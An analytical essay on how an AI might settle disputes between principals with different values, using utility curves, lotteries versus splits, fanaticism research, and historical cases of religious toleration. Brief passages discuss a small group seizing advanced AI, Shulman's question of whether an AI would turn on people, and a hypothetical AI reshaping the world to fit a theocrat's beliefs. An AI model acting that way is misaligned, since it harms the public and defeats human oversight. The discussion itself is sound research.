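Political systems can further magnify a minority's influence. Adherents and sympathisers of Christian nationalism make up about a third of American adults but 56% of Republicans, according to PRRI. They are most common in the states where Republicans hold the most legislative seats. In Arkansas, 54% of residents are adherents or sympathisers, and Republicans hold about four fifths of the seats. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a faction that controlled a fiftieth of the country's output would have as much economic weight as the three fanatical regimes together. But most members of this faction are sympathisers, three quarters of whom reject the statement about violence, and the faction's stated aims concern American law.

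China, with an economy worth about $20 trillion, matters for the same reason. Althaus and colleagues think the Communist Party has long since replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, though it still enforces ideological conformity. They cite a Pew Research Center analysis that found 40% of party members believe in feng shui, which Marxist materialism rules out. If most members joined for their careers, the party's official doctrine is weak evidence of what they would accept in a bargain.

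Population and output may matter little if a few people control the most capable AI. The leading developers are mainly in the United States, and Althaus and colleagues think the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up. They worry more that a small group could seize or steal an advanced system, and note that it might not need a state to do enormous harm. The outcome would then depend on whether a few founders, engineers or heads of government thought a part of the future was worth having, and very little on how many of the public hold such values.

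There seems to be no survey of how many AI developers, or officials who oversee them, hold universalist or absolute values. Their public statements are some evidence. Althaus and colleagues think Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they took power, and Hitler had set out his views in a book. But people who want to appear reasonable can leave such views out of what they publish, and politicians may sound more absolute than they are to keep their followers' trust.

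Testing people in these positions would be one way to learn more. Althaus and colleagues suggest ideally screening AI company staff and the relevant officials for fanatical and malevolent traits. But they think most existing tests of malevolence are almost useless, and that developing tests people couldn't fake would take a long time for either trait. They also doubt that AI companies or the US government would reject otherwise strong candidates because of the results.

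## Whether reflection and abundance would change these values

Surveys and tests measure what people want now. A powerful AI might serve principals who are millions of times richer than people are today, or act on what its principals would want after long reflection instead of on what they say they want. Either difference could change the shape of their utility curves.

### What wealth does to the curve

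William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think that after AI transforms the economy, the people in charge could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Someone with little money spends it on food, housing and comfort, and each of these matters less as they get more of it. Once they have nearly enough, they gain most by spending extra money on whatever loses value most slowly as they get more of it. So a very rich person can end up spending almost all their money on something they care about only weakly.

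Suppose a person gets a utility of 2√a from spending a units on themselves and 0.01 from each unit they give to a cause. The next unit of personal spending adds 1/√a, which falls to 0.01 when a reaches 10,000. So the person spends the first 10,000 units on themselves and gives the rest to the cause. The table gives the utility of getting half of the total for certain, on a scale where a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth 0.5.

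| Total resources | Portion of the total that would go to the cause | Utility of a sure half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.707 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.667 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.545 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.505 |

Wealth removes nearly all of this person's reason to prefer the split, but it never makes them prefer the lottery. The split keeps a small advantage because someone who loses the lottery has nothing to live on. If the loser always kept 10,000 units, the person would be indifferent. So if abundance makes values linear, the usual argument that compromise works like insurance no longer applies, and any gains from a deal must come from differences in what each side wants.

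One guess, in the online post *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, is that human utility is convex at first, then concave for a while, and linear at the extremes, where concern for things outside one's own life dominates.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning also covers convex wants, which would eventually outweigh the others as wealth grew. Someone might value each unit spent on famine relief at 1 and also want to build a monument, whose value is the square of the units spent on it divided by a million. With 1,000 units, relief is worth 1,000 and the monument 1. With ten million, relief is worth 10 million and the monument 100 million, so this person would spend everything on the monument, and a guaranteed five million would be worth only a quarter as much to them as the full ten million. A want like this might never affect a decision in an ordinary life. Tomasik may be right that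 few people today behave as if their returns were increasing, but their behavior is weak evidence about wants that only great wealth would bring out.

Universalist values usually depend on the fraction of the world that follows a rule, which growth doesn't change. But wealth can weaken a person's other reasons to avoid gambling. A believer who wants God's law everywhere may also want a safe home and a good school for their children, and might not risk losing them. If they were sure to have both whoever won, their choice between the split and the lottery would depend only on their universalist aim.

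### Which wants are hungriest

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues think that moral preferences tend to need more resources than selfish ones, citing Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. An egoist has no use for an empty galaxy far away, while a utilitarian may see it as an enormous waste. Shulman's paper is about whether an AI would turn on people. It suggests building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, because an AI that could get most of what it wants by cooperating has little reason to risk a fight. By the same logic, people whose moral aims grow with resources are harder to satisfy with a modest guaranteed share than people who want a comfortable life.

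Whether the rich turn to moral aims is less clear. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that yields $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6% of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as weak evidence that far greater wealth would not make people much more generous. The evidence is weak partly because many rich people leave large gifts in their wills, and partly because a billionaire is still poor compared with someone who owns a galaxy. In the example above, a person gives nothing with 9,000 units but gives away 99% with a million.

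A desire that weakens only slowly as it is satisfied need not be generous. Some people might want to collect galaxies the way others collect coins, or want more and more shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the general population, but they could still be a small minority of that group.

Status is another want that wealth may not satisfy. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into those we feel whatever our neighbours have and those we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He expected economic growth to satisfy the first kind within a century, but thought the second "may indeed be insatiable". The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that as growth makes ordinary goods plentiful, people compete harder for things that only a few can have,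 such as a house with an unspoiled view. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of rivals who each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other.

If Keynes and Hirsch are right, abundance gives standing more weight. In the earlier example, a principal who values both resources and the ratio of its strength to its rival's does better with the lottery once standing has more than about 45% of the weight. Growing wealth could push someone past that point. But if two rivals care about the gap between them instead of the ratio, they will never both want the lottery, however much the gap matters to them. The surveys of relative income compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether the same people care more about rank as they get richer.

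Wealth also affects when it is best to bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if groups with different aims struck a deal now, people with modest wants might get nearly everything they care about with a small fraction of the resources. Once those people are very rich, their remaining wants are linear in resources and take much more to satisfy.

### What an absolutist would want on reflection

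An AI could do what its user asks for today, or what the user would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the person they wish to be. Philosophers of AI call the second approach preference idealization, and some hope that few absolute claims would remain after it.

There is good reason to hope that reflection would change these values, because many absolute claims depend on facts. Someone may want to end idolatry because God forbids it, but that reason fails if there is no God or if God never forbade it. Tomasik notes that religious disputes are, at least in theory, disputes about facts, and hopes that very rational agents would mostly settle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect advanced AI to clear up many factual mistakes, along with errors of reasoning that people recognise once somebody points them out. On a small scale, Baron and Leshner's students gave up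 some of their absolutes after thinking about exceptions for a few minutes.

Indifference to numbers seems especially unlikely to survive reflection. People who say that one violation is as bad as a hundred can ask themselves whether they would make any effort to prevent ninety-nine of the hundred. If they would, they think fewer is better, and their value curve becomes straighter even though they still want the rule to hold everywhere. Other sources of convexity would survive because they are not mistakes. For example, countries could not all stop vaccinating against smallpox until it was gone everywhere, and more information would confirm this.

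Althaus and colleagues doubt that idealization would help with fanatics. A fanatic may reject the idea that knowing more should change his beliefs, since nothing could improve on God's word, and may wish to be even more devout and zealous. They imagine the leader of a theocracy who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI acting in his interests might spare him this by changing the world to match his beliefs instead. As a real example of someone trying to make the world match his beliefs, they cite Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

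Their argument is strongest when the fanatic chooses how the reflection works. If there were no God, and the AI corrected only his factual beliefs and then worked out what he would want, his wish to be more devout would no longer have a basis. But he would never agree to that procedure, so someone would have to impose it on him.

Even people who welcome reflection have to choose how to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several of these choices, such as how much weight people give their first intuitions, which arguments they count as good, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. They compare people to politicians, who pick advisers that share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A believer, for example, could ask an AI to reflect for a million years on what scripture requires and never let it question scripture.

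Wanting to protect one's values from change is also normal. Tomasik uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed. He also describes Farmer Joe, who thinks African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. By Joe's standards, even a sound argument would harm him if it changed his mind, so Tomasik suggests offering him something he wants, like a couple of shirts, in return for listening. This might work on Joe, since his side has little chance of winning, but a ruler with a superintelligent AI would have less need for what others could offer.

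Some survey results suggest that resistance to evidence is common outside fanatical movements too. Althaus and colleagues report that around 20% of people in Western societies don't think their beliefs should be based on evidence, and that 30% of Americans would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. People who give these answers to abstract questions may still change their minds when they hear a good argument. Althaus and colleagues also think that many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and that many can reform. Reflection might therefore greatly reduce the number of fanatics without changing the minds of their leaders, who would be the ones giving orders to the AI.

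Reflection could also produce new universalists. People now widely agree on goods like health and wealth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of this agreement to such goods being useful for almost any purpose. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Tomasik thinks the direction is partly predictable and expects concern for animals to grow a great deal in the coming decades. Someone who concludes through reflection that farming animals is wrong usually believes that no one should do it. If they count each animal, the value they place on reducing farming rises in proportion to the number of animals spared.

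### How exclusive beliefs have changed

In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked high-school students in Muncie, Indiana, whether Christianity was the one true religion and all peoples should be converted to it. More than nine in ten said yes. When researchers repeated the question in 1977, fewer than half did. The question measures universalism more closely than most modern survey questions because it covers all peoples. The results come from a single town, though, and some of the later students may have held the belief but thought it rude to say so.

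The evidence for the whole world is thinner. The World Values Survey began asking people only in the 2010s whether their religion is the only acceptable one, which is too recent to separate a trend from noise. On values more broadly, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the survey's finding that societies become less traditional as they industrialise, and later put more weight on self-expression. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared the survey's results from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries' values had diverged, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest.

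Generational differences don't suggest rapid change either. In Pew Research Center's survey of Muslims in 39 countries, older and younger people mostly gave similar answers about making sharia the law. In the few countries with a clear gap, older people were more in favour.

Values can also gain influence without anyone changing their mind. Althaus and colleagues note that religious fundamentalists have more children than secular people, and that this gap matters more as birth rates fall. Patient people may also gain influence through wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who care about the distant future as much as the present will save more, so their share of the world's wealth will grow, whether they are altruists or followers of a misguided ideology.

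It would help to know why exclusive beliefs declined where they did. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three explanations for the spread of liberal values. The countries that industrialised first and won the major wars may have happened to hold them, industrial economies may reward them, or trade and the fear of war may reward conformity. None of these explanations depends on people thinking harder about ethics, and the second would no longer apply in an economy that didn't need human labour.

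### Churches that came to accept toleration

In 1598 Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes, which gave Protestants limited rights to worship after more than thirty years of religious war. He explained in the preamble that God had not yet allowed all of Henry's subjects to worship in one form. Most French Catholics accepted the edict because they could not defeat the Protestants, but they still hoped for a single church. By 1685 the Protestants had long since lost their fortresses, and Henry's grandson Louis XIV revoked the edict. About 200,000 Protestants fled the country. Toleration had changed French Catholics' expectations without changing their goal, and the crown ended it once it was no longer necessary.

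The papacy took much longer to accept toleration, but the change went deeper. In 1864, more than two centuries after Innocent X rejected the religious terms of Westphalia, Pius IX condemned the view that everyone should be free to choose their religion. The French bishop Félix Dupanloup defended him by arguing that a state would ideally uphold the Catholic faith alone, but that Catholics could accept religious freedom where they had no better option. This argument changed what Catholics could expect without changing their ideal.

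In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops, declared by 2,308 votes to 70 that everyone has a right to religious freedom. The bishops based this right on human dignity, so it applied in Catholic countries too. They also repeated that the Catholic faith is the one true religion, which everyone has a duty to seek. By giving up coercion but keeping the universal claim, they moved from what Nozick called imperialistic utopianism to missionary utopianism.

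A church's conduct where it is strong can show whether its values have changed or only its expectations. In Spain, a 1953 agreement with the Vatican had made Catholicism the nation's only religion. After the Second Vatican Council, the Spanish government passed a law in 1967 that let other faiths worship in public. By 1965 the Church had lost most of its power to coerce, and it needed religious freedom for its own members under communist governments. These facts help explain the timing, but the bishops could have gone on using Dupanloup's distinction, which already allowed Catholics to ask for freedom wherever they were weak.

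MacAskill and Moorhouse give an American example in which government pressure changed people's behaviour before their beliefs changed. Mormons practised polygamy as a religious duty, and the US government tried to stop them, eventually by seizing church property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that they should give it up. Some believers refused, and small breakaway groups still practise polygamy. But the children of those who had obeyed reluctantly grew up believing the rule was right, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

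In all three cases people changed their expectations before their values, and in France their values hardly changed. The Catholic and Mormon changes took generations. During that time believers lived under governments they could not control, and younger believers replaced older ones. A movement that gained complete power would not live under such a government. Althaus and colleagues add that advanced technology might let a dictator live and rule indefinitely, so no younger generation would take over.

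## When a lottery beats a compromise

People settle disputes according to the values they hold at the time. In any large group, some will be content with a modest share, while others will think the same share almost worthless.

Suppose three principals have equal claims. A's utility is the square root of its share, and B's and C's are the squares of theirs. An equal split gives A a utility of 0.58 but gives B and C only 0.11 each. A lottery with equal odds of winning everything gives each an expected utility of 0.33, so B and C prefer the lottery and A prefers the split.

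### Splitting and drawing at once

All three can do better than the draw. Suppose A gets a sure 15%, and B and C toss a coin for the other 85%. A's utility is the square root of 0.15, or 0.39. B and C each have an even chance of a prize worth 0.72, so their expected utility is 0.36. The deal works because A values certainty and B and C prefer to gamble. Any sure share for A between about 11% and 18% leaves all three better off than the draw. With less, A would do better in the full draw, and with more, B and C would.

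The bargain changes if the three get an equal split unless they agree on something else. A then has a utility of 0.58 without any agreement, so it has no reason to accept 15%. B and C can still gain by leaving A its third and tossing a coin for their combined two thirds. This doubles their expected utility to 0.22 each and takes nothing from A, so they don't need A's permission.

So much depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the principals fail to agree. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) treat a person torn between moral theories as a group of owners, and the fallback depends on what is in dispute. If a resource is divisible, each theory owns a share of it. If the choice can't be divided, each theory holds a lottery ticket, and the theories can make contracts before the draw. In one of their cases, someone can save the giraffes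 trapped in one mineshaft or the canaries trapped in another. A coin toss between the two is worth 15 to one theory and 7.5 to the other. Doing nothing lets some of each survive, which is worth 16 and 8, so both theories agree in advance to do nothing instead of holding the draw.

The number of draws matters too. Lloyd points out that if a resource comes in many indivisible units and the theories draw lots for each one separately, the result approaches a proportional split as the units get smaller. He counts this in the lottery's favour, but B and C need a single draw for the whole resource. A hundred separate draws for 1% each would leave each of them with about a third, worth about 0.11.

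### When only the whole will do

Now suppose that B and C value only total victory, so that 99% is worth no more to them than nothing. Guaranteeing A 15%, or even 1%, would leave them no chance of getting what they value. No mixture improves on the equal draw for all three. If B and C each keep a one-in-three chance of everything, A gets nothing two thirds of the time. In the remaining third, A can get at most everything, which the equal draw already gives A.

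The parties can then bargain only over the odds, unless B and C want different rules to hold everywhere and can trade them in a package. If the fallback is an equal split, A gets 0.58 and B and C get nothing they value. A would be just as happy with a 58% chance of everything, which leaves B and C a 21% chance each.

| Arrangement | A | B and C, if utility is s squared | B and C, if only total victory counts |
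|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Draw for everything at equal odds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A gets 15%, B and C toss a coin for the rest | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A gets a third, B and C toss a coin for the rest | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Draw with a 58% chance for A and 21% each for B and C | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

### Making the loser accept the result

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that two rivals who both want everything would do better to hold a lottery than to fight, because war is itself a lottery and destroys some of the prize. Suppose the rivals are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each expects 0.4 from fighting (half of the remaining 0.8) and 0.5 from a coin toss. A lottery with the same odds as the war is always better for both, even if the prize can't be divided and both sides like risk. The political scientist James Fearon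 had argued that an indivisible prize could explain why rational states fight, since there might be no settlement that both preferred to war.

The loser of a lottery gets nothing by honouring the result. If it still has its army, it can expect 0.4 from fighting, so it will fight. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can still go to court. A lottery therefore needs an enforcer that can overpower either side. An equal split between two rivals with linear utility is more stable, because each holds 0.5 and would expect only 0.4 from breaking the deal. So unbreakable contracts, which MacAskill and Moorhouse hope advanced AI could make possible, matter more for a lottery than for a split.

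Splits can fail when power shifts quickly, because a side in decline may expect its rival to demand more later and prefer to fight now. In Powell's model, if both sides care a lot about the future and war destroys a fifth of the value, this happens when the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. An enforced lottery for everything avoids this problem because it leaves no rival whose power could grow.

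### Leaving sacred matters to chance

People have sometimes cast lots over religious questions. In the ninth century a Danish fleet was about to plunder Birka, a Swedish trading town. According to the *Life of Anskar*, an early biography that Fordham University hosts in translation, an exiled Swedish king with the fleet proposed casting lots to learn whether the gods wanted the attack. The lots came out against it, and the Danes sacked a Slavic town instead.

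Anskar, a Christian missionary, later asked to preach in Sweden again. *The History of the Swedes* dates this to 853 and says the assembly decided to consult the sacred lots. According to *The National Church of Sweden*, the king and his nobles wanted the gods' advice on whether to encourage the mission. The lots favoured Anskar, and the king let the mission go ahead.

The Swedes and the Danes both believed that the gods controlled the lots, so they could accept the result as the gods' decision. Someone who thinks a draw is only chance has no such reason to accept it. Each draw also settled less than a whole way of life. The Swedes were deciding whether to allow preaching, and the Danes whether to attack one town.

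Iceland came closer to a winner-take-all gamble. Around the year 1000, its pagans and Christians had formed two armed camps. According to Christianity Today (1999), both sides agreed to live under one law, pagan or Christian, before they knew which it would be. Thorgeir, the official who recited the law at the assembly, lay silent for a day and a night and then announced that everyone should be Christian. He was a pagan himself, which may have helped the losers accept it.

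But the two sides had trusted a respected man's judgement, not chance, and his ruling softened the defeat. Manea notes in *Christianization of Iceland* that the new law tolerated private pagan worship. That exception lasted only a few years.

Experiments suggest that people dislike leaving grave matters to chance even when they see no reason to prefer either option. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked Dutch students about an old woman and a young man who both needed the only free place in intensive care. The young man had caused the accident that injured them, but he could expect to live longer. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59% thought they were equally strong. Of those asked what the doctors should do, only 17% chose to toss a coin. When the choice was between a play and a concert, 52% chose the coin.

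The students accepted the coin more readily when the story stressed the conflict. In a later experiment, 23% chose it in the ordinary version and 48% chose it when two doctors held stubbornly to opposite views. The second version is more like a dispute between principals, although the students were deciding for other people and had nothing to lose. In a large Swiss survey about where to put nuclear waste, which Keren and Teigen also cite, only 26% of people found a lottery acceptable. None of these studies offered a split that some participants would have thought worthless, so they can't show whether people like B and C would share this aversion to lotteries.

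### People who will take no risk at all

Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means that if someone prefers a first outcome to a second, and the second to a third, they must find some gamble between the first and third exactly as good as the second. Suppose C holds a shrine. C's best outcome is to keep the shrine and gain everything else, the middle outcome is to keep only the shrine, and the worst is to lose the shrine. If C refuses to risk the shrine at any odds, no such gamble exists.

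As with the lexical ordering described earlier, no single utility scale can represent C's preferences. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the shrine alone must have a utility above every number below 1, because C prefers it to any gamble on the best outcome. But its utility must also be less than 1, because C prefers the best outcome to the shrine alone, and no number meets both conditions. So comparing u(p) with p can't predict what C will do.

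Such a principal isn't necessarily confused. Lloyd cites the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, who argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts and that risk changes which act a person is performing. On this view, gambling with a shrine may be wrong in itself, however good the odds. Baron and Leshner's students seem to have disagreed about this, since some rejected even the tiniest chance of harm and others accepted it.

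This kind of refusal is an obstacle only when the principal already has something sacred to lose. If B holds nothing it values and wants everything, it can satisfy continuity and would prefer a lottery at almost any odds to a split. The others could accommodate C by guaranteeing it the shrine and drawing lots for the rest, which is another mixture of split and lottery. This won't work if B thinks the shrine is an idol, because even if B won the lottery, it couldn't remove the thing it most wants gone.

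Principals who, like the Quaker, object on principle to signing may refuse both a split and a draw, and the others would then have to impose an arrangement. They could set aside some territory for an objector whose rule covers only its own conduct, or hold a lottery ticket in the name of one whose rule must hold everywhere. The ticket would require nothing of the objector unless it won.

### When it pays to misreport

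Under any rule, some principals could gain by misrepresenting what they want. In the negotiation over A's sure share, with an equal draw as the fallback, B and C would accept any figure up to 18%, so A gains by claiming that it would take no less than 17%. If A insists on a full third, the deal fails and A gets 0.33 from the draw, when it could have had 0.39. B and C can exaggerate similarly by claiming that anything under 88% is useless to them. Powell lists this kind of private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, among the main reasons bargaining ends in war.

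A cruder rule would split everything equally unless somebody declares that only the whole counts, in which case everyone would get an equal chance at the whole. This rewards false declarations. If B has utility s squared and can toss a coin with C for their combined two thirds, B's expected utility is 0.22 if it is honest and 0.33 if it lies. The lie lowers A's expected utility from 0.58 to 0.33.

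The temptation to lie mostly disappears if anyone who demands a draw must offer A good enough odds to make up for the certainty it loses. A false declaration then gets B 0.21, slightly less than the 0.22 it could get honestly. But A now has a reason to lie in the opposite direction. If A can convince others that its utility is the cube root of its share, it can demand a 69% chance of everything. An agent running the settlement can therefore predict who will exaggerate, and how, from the fallback it chooses.

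No principal gains by claiming that its cause is astronomically important, at least under the Nash bargaining solution. Kaczmarek and colleagues show that multiplying one side's values by ten doesn't change the result. If one religion says that a donation would save a soul from eternal damnation, that claim doesn't give it control of the money. It could still influence the result by claiming a steeper curve.

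A principal that values only total victory may also have reasons to hide this. B might claim to be content with a third if it thinks that holding a third gives it a better chance of eventually seizing the rest than the draw would. If the draw is equal, that chance must be above 33% for the lie to be worthwhile. If the draw must compensate A, the chance only has to be above 21%, so the fairer odds make lying more tempting. Secure borders would reduce this temptation by lowering B's chance of seizing the rest.

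### Who should bear the cost

A might object that the deal giving it 15% leaves it with less than half of the third it can claim, only because it is easier to satisfy than B and C. Lloyd's complaint that a theory's share should not depend on its attitude to risk applies here. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about money in 1981. He doubted that people with expensive tastes are entitled to more money because they need more to be as satisfied as others.

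B and C can reply that they are asking only for what they have a claim to. An equal split gives them the same resources as A but, if they value only total victory, nothing they want. The draw that gives A a 58% chance answers both complaints. B and C get a chance of what they want, though with lower odds than A, and A is as well off as it was with its guaranteed third.

This assumes that A is entitled to a third. If the three would otherwise race for control, A has only a one-in-three chance anyway, so it loses nothing in an equal draw, and a sure 15% is an improvement. Tomasik thinks shares in a compromise have to follow each side's chance of winning a fight, even though this offends the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. A legal settlement made before anyone has the power to seize everything could start from equal shares instead, which would favour principals like A.

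Some options may not belong in a lottery at all. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss someone who is 10% confident that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% confident that they should not. One of the three philosophers finds a lottery at those odds plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose whichever option would be most likely to win the lottery, but between principals this would give the strongest one everything.

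A better answer for principals is to limit what any winner may do to the losers. If B's total victory means that its law holds everywhere but people may worship as they like at home, B loses nothing under the limit. If B needs everyone to convert, winning under the limit is worthless to B, but B has no good complaint, because a fair chance to govern doesn't include a chance to force people's consciences.

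### How many such principals, and how large their claims

The number of principals that gain little from a part affects which arrangements are possible. Suppose that B has utility s squared and that C, like A, has the square root. B needs a sure 58% to match its one-in-three chance of everything, while A and C need 11% each. These shares total 80%, and the remaining 20% can be divided in many ways that leave all three better off than the draw would. When both B and C have utility s squared, they need 58% each, which is more than 100% together, so only an arrangement that includes a gamble can match the draw for everyone. When both value only total victory, no arrangement improves on the draw.

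If principals that value only the whole have a small combined claim, q, accommodating them takes little from the others. An agent could first hold a lottery in which one of them wins everything with probability q. If none of them wins, the other principals divide the whole in proportion to their claims. One of these others with square-root utility and a claim to s has an expected utility of √s × √(1 − q), compared with √s in a plain split.

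| Combined claim of those who value only the whole | Loss to each of the others |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 67% | 42% |

On average, the others lose at most the fraction q, whatever the shape of their curves, because they keep at least their original share whenever they win. But they also face a q chance of losing everything, which someone who refuses any risk to a sacred thing won't accept even when q is 1%. If the people demanding the draw are fanatics, the others may prefer to leave them 1% of the territory, where neighbours could restrain them, rather than give them a 1% chance of taking all of it.

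A principal with claim p that values only the whole loses p by taking a split instead of a draw, so its loss grows in proportion to its claim. If its utility is the square of its share, it loses p − p², which is about 0.01 for a claim of 1%, peaks at 0.25 for a claim of half and falls to 0.09 for a claim of 90%.

Large claims are therefore the hardest to handle when the claimant values only the whole. Suppose one principal has a 90% claim and sees no value in getting 99%. The draw leaves each of the others with about 68% less than the split would give them, and the large claimant has little reason to offer them better odds, because it would probably win a fight. If every principal values only the whole, the draw makes nobody worse off, since a split would be worthless to all of them.
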